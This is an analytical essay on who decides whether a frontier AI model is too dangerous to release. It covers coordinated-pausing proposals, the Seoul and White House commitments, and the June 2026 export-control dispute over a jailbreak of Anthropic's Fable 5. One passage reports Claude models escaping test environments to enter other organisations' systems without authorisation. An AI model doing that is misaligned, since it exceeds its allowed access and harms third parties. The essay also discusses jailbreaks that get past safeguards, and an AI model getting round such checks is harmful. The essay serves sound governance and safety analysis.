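# Who decides whether an AI model is too dangerous to release when developers, governments and outside evaluators disagree

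## Release agreements, danger thresholds and what the parties can disagree about

In a release agreement, several AI developers promise to withhold models that meet a stated condition. These developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The condition concerns dangerous abilities, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The withholding threshold is the level of dangerous capability or risk at which the agreement forbids release. The threshold determination is the formal finding, made for each new model, of whether it reaches that threshold. Developers, governments and the organisations that test models disagree about who should make this determination.

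Besides the developer, two kinds of organisation have some of the skill needed to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. An outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, tests models or audits developers and is neither a developer nor a government body. A government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute, is a state body that tests AI models. The question of who decides stopped being hypothetical in June 2026, with the dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

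### From a sentence to a test result

Release agreements first state a danger threshold in words. An agreement might, for example, forbid the release of any model that gives people without laboratory training significant help in producing a dangerous virus. Testers won't have people try to make one, so they use substitute tasks. They ask the model questions about laboratory technique and compare its answers with those of experts. They can test for computer attacks more directly, by having the model try to break into an isolated practice network. In the most expensive tests, they recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and see how far each group gets with a harmless version of the procedure.

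A model's test results depend a good deal on the tester's effort. A model that fails a task when given a one-line instruction may succeed with a more detailed prompt, software tools, a hundred attempts instead of one, or further training on similar tasks. Testers call this work elicitation, and its aim is to draw out the most a model can do. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this work, which makes the model appear less capable than it is. A reader therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model was weak or the test was.

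Someone must then decide whether the score meets the written threshold. Suppose the model answers laboratory questions as well as a doctoral student does. Evaluators would still have to judge whether that amounts to "significant help" for an amateur, and asking the model more questions would not settle it. The result also depends on safeguards, the measures that limit what users can get from a model, such as refusals, filters and account checks. The same model can be above a threshold with its safeguards off and below it with them on, so an agreement has to specify whether the threshold applies with or without safeguards.

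### Why the parties need one finding

A company can apply a private rule however it likes, but parties to an agreement have less freedom because each gives something up on the understanding that the others will too. The sacrifice is large, since a company that withholds a finished model earns nothing from it while a rival's model is on sale.

Suppose two developers bound by a release agreement have models of about the same strength. The first finds its model above the danger threshold and withholds it. The second finds its own model below the threshold and releases it. The second may have cheated or tested carelessly, or it may be right and the first too cautious. Unless both agreed in advance whose judgment would settle the question, the first developer cannot tell a breach of the agreement from an honest difference of opinion, and it has little reason to withhold its next model.

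### Coordinated pausing, a model agreement

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out in *Coordinated pausing* what a full agreement of this kind could look like. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had let an outside evaluator, ARC Evals (since renamed METR), examine GPT-4 and two early Claude models. ARC Evals had concluded that the versions it tested lacked the dangerous capabilities it was looking for, but nobody had settled what should happen if an evaluator did find such capabilities.

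The scheme has five steps. To "fail" an evaluation, in this context, means to show the dangerous ability.

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A frontier model is one that comes close to or exceeds the average capability of the best existing models, and that also differs from others in scale, design or its mix of abilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training it further. The developer also pauses the development and deployment of similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and holds back related research.
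3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls, for instance release in stages or limits on who may use it.
5. Developers resume only when the model reaches a safety threshold. This might sensibly be stricter than the danger threshold that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

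This covers training and publication as well as release. The third step matters most for who decides, because it obliges a company to stop work over a competitor's model that it has probably never examined. A company seems unlikely to do that based on a finding it does not trust. Conversely, Alaga and Schuett point out that where different auditors test different developers, a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

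The scheme does not specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause. A high threshold would keep pauses rare, which matters because they are so intrusive, but it could also let a dangerous model through and defeat the purpose. Alaga and Schuett call the balance an open question. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that developers should pause if tests detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Such broad agreement is rare in this field, but I suspect much of it depends on the word "sufficiently", which each respondent could interpret differently.

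The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who runs the tests, who polices the pause and who ends it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, a third party or both | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers only | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers collectively |
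| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think voluntary pausing is the easiest option to bring about because it is closest to what companies already do, but they would prefer any of the other three options. Nobody can reliably make a company comply with a voluntary pause, and one developer that stays out might be enough to cause severe harm.

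### What developers have signed

Existing commitments fall short of a release agreement. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the South Korean and British governments in May 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, to assess its models against those thresholds, and to publish a framework explaining how it would do so. In the strongest clause, each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the threshold.

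The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to withhold models that exceed a danger threshold, but each company sets its own threshold and judges its own models against it. Companies are supposed to take advice from trusted outsiders when setting thresholds, including their home governments where appropriate. Two companies could still apply their thresholds in good faith to equally capable models, and one could release its model while the other withheld, without either breaking its commitment.

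President Donald Trump and executives from six American technology companies signed a common text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) The executives were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but their companies did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Stan also cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang gathered support for it.

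The document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into systems. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that the company brings in to make the same checks. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the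 company deals with what they find.

None of the four layers gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release, and the accord sets no threshold at which a model must be withheld. The external auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, so a company could pass the audit with an extremely dangerous model if its monitoring had correctly registered the danger. The committee of the developer's own board comes closest to having a veto, since it must ensure that the company remedies problems and could conceivably insist on a delay.

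The accord also does not define who counts as an independent evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is clear from the accord's terms. When an evaluator reports a serious flaw, Desai would still have the developer decide whether to restrict the release.

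Enforcement is equally weak. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse them. Those agencies would mostly act after the harm was done. Basu (2026) describes the accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formalised self-regulation, and Amodei stressed on the day that it was only "a start". The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text allows for later laws, so the accord could still lead to a shared threshold.

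One part of the accord, the clause on hacking, applies to harm during testing, which a promise not to release a model would not prevent. The clause follows a series of incidents that Mascellino (2026) summarises in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own.

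### Four kinds of disagreement

Even if developers signed a release agreement with a common threshold, they could still disagree about a particular model. What they disagree about matters, because evidence that would settle one dispute can be useless in another. The examples that follow are invented.

The parties may disagree about what the model can do. Suppose the danger threshold is breaking into ten of fifty practice networks. In one evaluator's test, the model breaks into three. A second evaluator lets the same model keep notes, write its own tools and try again after a failure, and it breaks into twenty-two. The developer objects that no ordinary user would go to such lengths, and the second evaluator replies that a criminal group would do so within a month. This is a dispute about facts, and more testing can narrow it if there is time.

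The parties can also agree on the results of a test but disagree about what the threshold means. Suppose a threshold forbids "significant help to novices", and in a trial, second-year biology students with the model complete five of eight laboratory steps while those without it complete three. The parties could still disagree about whether two extra steps are significant and whether a biology student is a novice, so somebody has to interpret the wording. Tighter drafting would help, but the drafters cannot foresee every model, and Alaga and Schuett expect that whoever decides when a pause may end will need discretion.

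The parties can also disagree about whether safeguards are adequate. Suppose they all accept that a model could, without safeguards, design an attack on the software that runs a power grid. Its developer proposes to release it behind a filter that stopped 998 of 1,000 dangerous requests in testing. After a week of trying, a specialist hired by the evaluator finds a phrasing that gets past the filter, and the developer closes the gap the next day. The developer thinks this shows that the system works, while the evaluator takes it as a sign that there are more such phrasings. Testing can inform this dispute too, but less conclusively, because a search that finds no gaps is only as informative as it was thorough. The answer can also go out of date, since the developer can loosen the filter after the determination as easily as it tightened it before.

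Finally, the parties may agree on all of this and still differ about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose they all estimate that releasing a model would add one chance in 20,000 per year of an attack that kills thousands of people, and that doctors would use the same model to catch illnesses they now miss. They could still disagree about whether to release it, and more testing would not settle the matter. An evaluator's skill in testing models gives it no special authority on this question, and most of the people who would bear the risk are not parties to the agreement. The signatories can settle part of this in advance by writing the threshold in terms of capability. If they write it in terms of risk, as the Seoul signatories did with the word "intolerable", they will have the same argument about every model.

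Disputes will usually mix these disagreements, and people do not always argue about what divides them. A developer that privately thinks a small risk is worth taking may find it easier to call the test unrealistic, because that sounds like a technical point. An evaluator with a low tolerance for risk is similarly tempted to keep asking for one more test. In either case, further results are unlikely to end the dispute.

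### Why open weights bring the decision forward

All of this takes time, and the model is already finished. An agreement therefore needs an interim rule on whether the developer may release the model while a dispute is pending. It also needs a burden of proof, to determine which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. How much the interim rule matters depends on the form in which the developer plans to release the model.

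A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. If the model is judged too dangerous a week after release, the developer can switch it off, tighten the filters or limit access to customers whose identity it has checked. These steps can't undo what users learned or did in that week, and customers who have built products on the model will object. Still, ending access removes most of the future risk, so parties to an agreement could reasonably allow some hosted models to be released before they resolve a disagreement.

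The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot get the copies back, and it cannot keep its safeguards in place because users can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. If the interim rule permits release during a dispute, a later decision that such a model is too dangerous cannot undo the release.

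Alaga and Schuett ran into this problem in the second step of their scheme, which requires developers to restrict access to models already in use that resemble the one that failed. Developers cannot do this for published models. Alaga and Schuett concluded that participating developers should not open-source frontier models and should offer them only as hosted services. They added that publishing less advanced models, which are the great majority, is often valuable to researchers and to society. An agreement could be less strict and allow open-weight release as long as a determination comes first.

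The determination would also be harder to make for a model with published weights than for a hosted one. Outsiders can go on improving published weights for years with better tools and further training, so testers have to estimate what a capable outsider with plenty of time could get the model to do. Under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out everything a model can do, is most serious for published weights because a stronger technique found six months later could be used on every copy.

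## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, a hosted model that Anthropic had released publicly three days earlier. By 10 p.m. that day, Anthropic had switched it off for all users worldwide. No release agreement was in force and the government had published no threshold, so officials and the company had to argue at the same time about where the threshold was and whether Fable 5 had crossed it.

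### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 grew out of a line of models that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell freely. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to vetted organisations, which were to use it to repair their own systems. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same model with heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking, and it went on general sale.

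A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval to deploy, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). It is unclear what such approval would have meant, since the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June made government vetting voluntary.

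Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

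Accounts of Friday differ. Officials say they spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Officials then had several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a Politico report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

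The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising that the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

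### What each party claimed

The government's public case came mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Nolan (2026) reports this account alongside Anthropic's in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Officials also said that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and felt that they had "proof".

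Officials' most serious claim about the workaround was that it opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If that is right, Anthropic was in effect selling the public a product it had promised to keep from them. In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported suspicions that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

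Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before launch, US and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would, if applied to every developer, "essentially halt all new model deployments". A source close to the company also denied to Fox Business that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

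Amazon has said very little beyond a spokesperson's statement that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed to Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. It is not clear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the government had asked. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had a good deal to lose by raising the alarm, which makes it hard to dismiss its report as an attack on a competitor.

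Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive work from the model, which should not count as a bypass and could never justify an export control. She added that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse for defenders. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she assessed Amazon's report rather than any tests the government had run.

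On 14 June a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening, including executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia, and more than 80 had signed by the next day. The signatories asked for an end to the controls and an open, scientific process for assessing AI risk. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi had the same ability, and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos added that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete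 attack without human help.

The letter is weaker evidence about the facts than the number of signatories suggests. Luta Security's post, written by one of them, says the others had not yet read the Amazon report. They could speak with authority about what defenders lose when a good model becomes unavailable, but their view of this jailbreak's severity relied on what they had heard.

### A dispute mainly about safeguards

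Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous without its safeguards. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 for that reason, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues from this that if users could easily bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the model could pose risks serious enough to justify government intervention. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether the safeguards were adequate.

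The dispute was partly over whether the jailbreak gave users anything that weaker models did not, a factual question that more testing could have narrowed. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could match the most worrying result in Amazon's report, which was code showing how to exploit one flaw. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because easy examples don't show what the same technique would yield on harder targets. Someone needed to test it on those targets and compare the results with other models' results. The government says it ran its own tests, but officials have described the results only in general terms.

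The two sides also differed over how much risk to accept. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think is currently impossible. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours when it tested the model, and that Anthropic disclosed this in the documentation it published with the model. In April the same institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the government took no action against that model. If any jailbreak is grounds for withdrawal, few current models could stay on sale.

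In response to the comparison with other models, an administration official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they fell below Mythos's level, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the government. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since a gap in safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. It also amounts to a threshold for withholding models, but the official defined that threshold only by reference to Mythos.

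Distrust between Anthropic and the government made the dispute harder to resolve. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a "supply chain risk" designation, which the Pentagon imposed after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Still, if the Post is right, Amazon's report gave some officials an opportunity to do what they already wanted to do, and better evidence about the jailbreak might not have changed their minds.

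### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning, but CAISI and the NSA judged the changes insufficient and Anthropic had to make more.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had weaker safeguards, because the government could choose who used it. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement, as well as foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US companies and agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline. On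 27 June it still lacked approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies had decided it was safe to release, according to sources in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors exchanges between user and model and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris had correctly predicted that any fix would disadvantage defenders in some way, though she had also doubted that a meaningful fix was possible.

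CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to go offline, and if CAISI rejected Anthropic's first improvements to them, it must have been applying an even stricter standard. CAISI may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot tell what they were from two words of praise reported by the company being tested.

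As conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It also said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

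### What the settlement left undecided

Lutnick set no criteria for using that power. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter of 30 June also gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and sets no standard for the rest of the industry. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the controls, so it was not neutral, but the omissions are clear. A developer preparing a model as capable as Mythos could not tell from the letter how good its safeguards would have to be.

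The settlement also produced no neutral finding on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic relied on its own tests and a reviewer it had picked, while the government relied on Amazon's report and its own agencies. The Commerce Department imposed the controls and, with other agencies, decided when Anthropic had done enough for them to be lifted. Days before the dispute, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which made it less likely that CAISI, the only body with access to both sets of safeguards, would explain its judgement.

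Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the government's powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this argument had some force. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export. Legion dropped the case once access returned, before any court had reviewed the order, so the government's authority to issue such an order remains untested.

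### A standing process for the next jailbreak

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a way to handle such incidents. CAISI and the NSA would meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks, in which they would reproduce the attack and variants of it, try it on models from across the industry, assess the danger, share the results within government and authorise publication when that was safe.

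The severity assessment in CNAS's proposal has four parts:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for a single request, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works only for a single exchange or also for long conversations and for extended tasks that the model carries out by itself.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
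- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

The government would match its response to the result. In the mildest cases, the developer would patch the jailbreak. In more serious cases, it might overhaul its safeguards or allow access only to users whose identity it had verified, and in the worst cases it would cut off public access.

By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low for universality and unlocks and would probably warrant a patch. By officials' account, it unlocked Mythos's full abilities and could have justified a shutdown. The scale cannot show which account is correct, but testing variants of the attack on several models would have addressed the central factual dispute. CNAS acknowledges that the process would only inform the government's decision. CAISI and the NSA would also still do the assessment, and a developer in Anthropic's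 position might not accept the NSA's findings as neutral, because the NSA had reportedly wanted the controls before Amazon found anything.

### One developer, one hosted model

The Fable 5 case involved a single developer. Competitors did not have to stop work because of the finding, as they would under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, and nobody had to apply the same test to two companies' models. The closest thing to a second case was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released only to a small group of partners on 26 June, before general release, at the government's request. OpenAI complied but objected to the process.

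The government acted against Fable 5 only after its release, once it had Amazon's report. Its own testers had seen the model beforehand and officials had let the launch go ahead, so the case offers little evidence about how well a government body would judge a model in advance. The order worked because Fable 5 was a hosted model, so Anthropic could end access within five hours of receiving the letter. The letter came three days after release, which would have been too late to withdraw an open-weight model.

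## The case for letting the developer decide

Developers already decide for themselves whether their models are too dangerous to release. The Seoul commitments left each company to apply its own thresholds, and the US government has rarely stepped in as it did with Fable 5. A release agreement could keep this arrangement. Each signatory would decide whether its own models cross the threshold, and the others would accept its decision.

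### What the developer knows and can do

The company that trained a new model knows it best. Its staff chose the training data, watched the model's abilities develop and often used early versions in their own work. They can also test versions that the public will never see. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company tested a variant with reduced safety training on covert influence campaigns. Testing such a variant gives a better idea of what the model could do if it never refused. An outside tester can do this only if the developer hands over the variant.

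The developer can also decide quickly. Between 9 June and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and had to decide on each one. When it sends its risk reports to outside reviewers, it gives them 30 days to comment. Waiting that long before each release would have taken four of the five months, though some of the waiting could have overlapped with other work. After release, the developer can restrict a hosted model without first convincing anyone else.

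Secrecy is another argument for letting the developer decide. A complete report on a model's biological abilities would show which steps towards a weapon the model gets right, and a complete account of its training would be valuable to competitors. Each additional organisation that holds this material adds to the risk of a leak.

Finally, the developer is accountable for the harm. If a release goes badly, the developer may lose customers and face lawsuits from victims, whereas an official who wrongly blocks a useful model loses little. This argument is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and a pandemic could cost far more than that.

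### Who signs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft. The report and the internal criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

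After approving the report, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report every three to six months and lets at least 200 employees read the full text. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it also publishes a risk analysis of that model. It describes a new model mainly in the system card, a long document on the tests and their results.

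Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the trust asks for it, or when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside party to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

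OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Staff write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model.

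Outsiders can't easily tell who has influence in this process. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it did not name the members of the advisory group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In July 2026 the company split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave the work to senior staff in other teams. A few weeks later it slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the critical threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that OpenAI has not said who made that decision. The decision is still good evidence that a developer will sometimes act against its commercial interest when it finds something alarming in testing.

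Google DeepMind tests its models for "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests, continues with a wider analysis of the model's abilities and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. For a model at a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, "an appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release.

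Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has about one page of rules on governance and another on updates and disclosures. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 version an improvement overall, partly because that version added lower capability levels for the company to track. But the review called the governance section thin and criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

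### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview off the market is the best example of a developer restraining itself. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards in detail, could think of only one precedent, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 out of general caution, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had a more specific reason, because Mowshowitz thought a public release would have exposed to attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all software, including every major operating system and browser.

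No law or agreement required Anthropic to withhold the model, and neither did its own policy. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not hacking. A judge limited to those thresholds would have had no grounds to stop a release. Anthropic's staff could see what the model did to real software, and they withheld the model because of it. This strongly supports letting the developer decide, because the drafters of an agreement will also fail to foresee some dangers.

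Anthropic's decision is weaker support for letting developers decide for themselves within an agreement. Competitors could not have predicted the decision from anything Anthropic had written, and Anthropic would not have broken a rule by deciding the other way. Anthropic also gave up less than it would have by shelving the model, because vetted organisations could use it in the meantime.

### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

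Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

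Anthropic has treated its recent models as above CB-1 and below CB-2, with varying confidence. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Although it had found Fable 5, the public version, to be below CB-2, it gave the model extra biological safeguards and kept them for later models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses this example to argue that companies make many of their real decisions in the grey area below a threshold, and proposes adding warning levels there.

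In November, Anthropic again found that its new model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. Among other tests, it had asked experts to work with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. The results come from the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*:

- Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what the participants submitted. The figure for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days.
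- Of 16 participants in each scenario, 13 and 14 respectively thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were, and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

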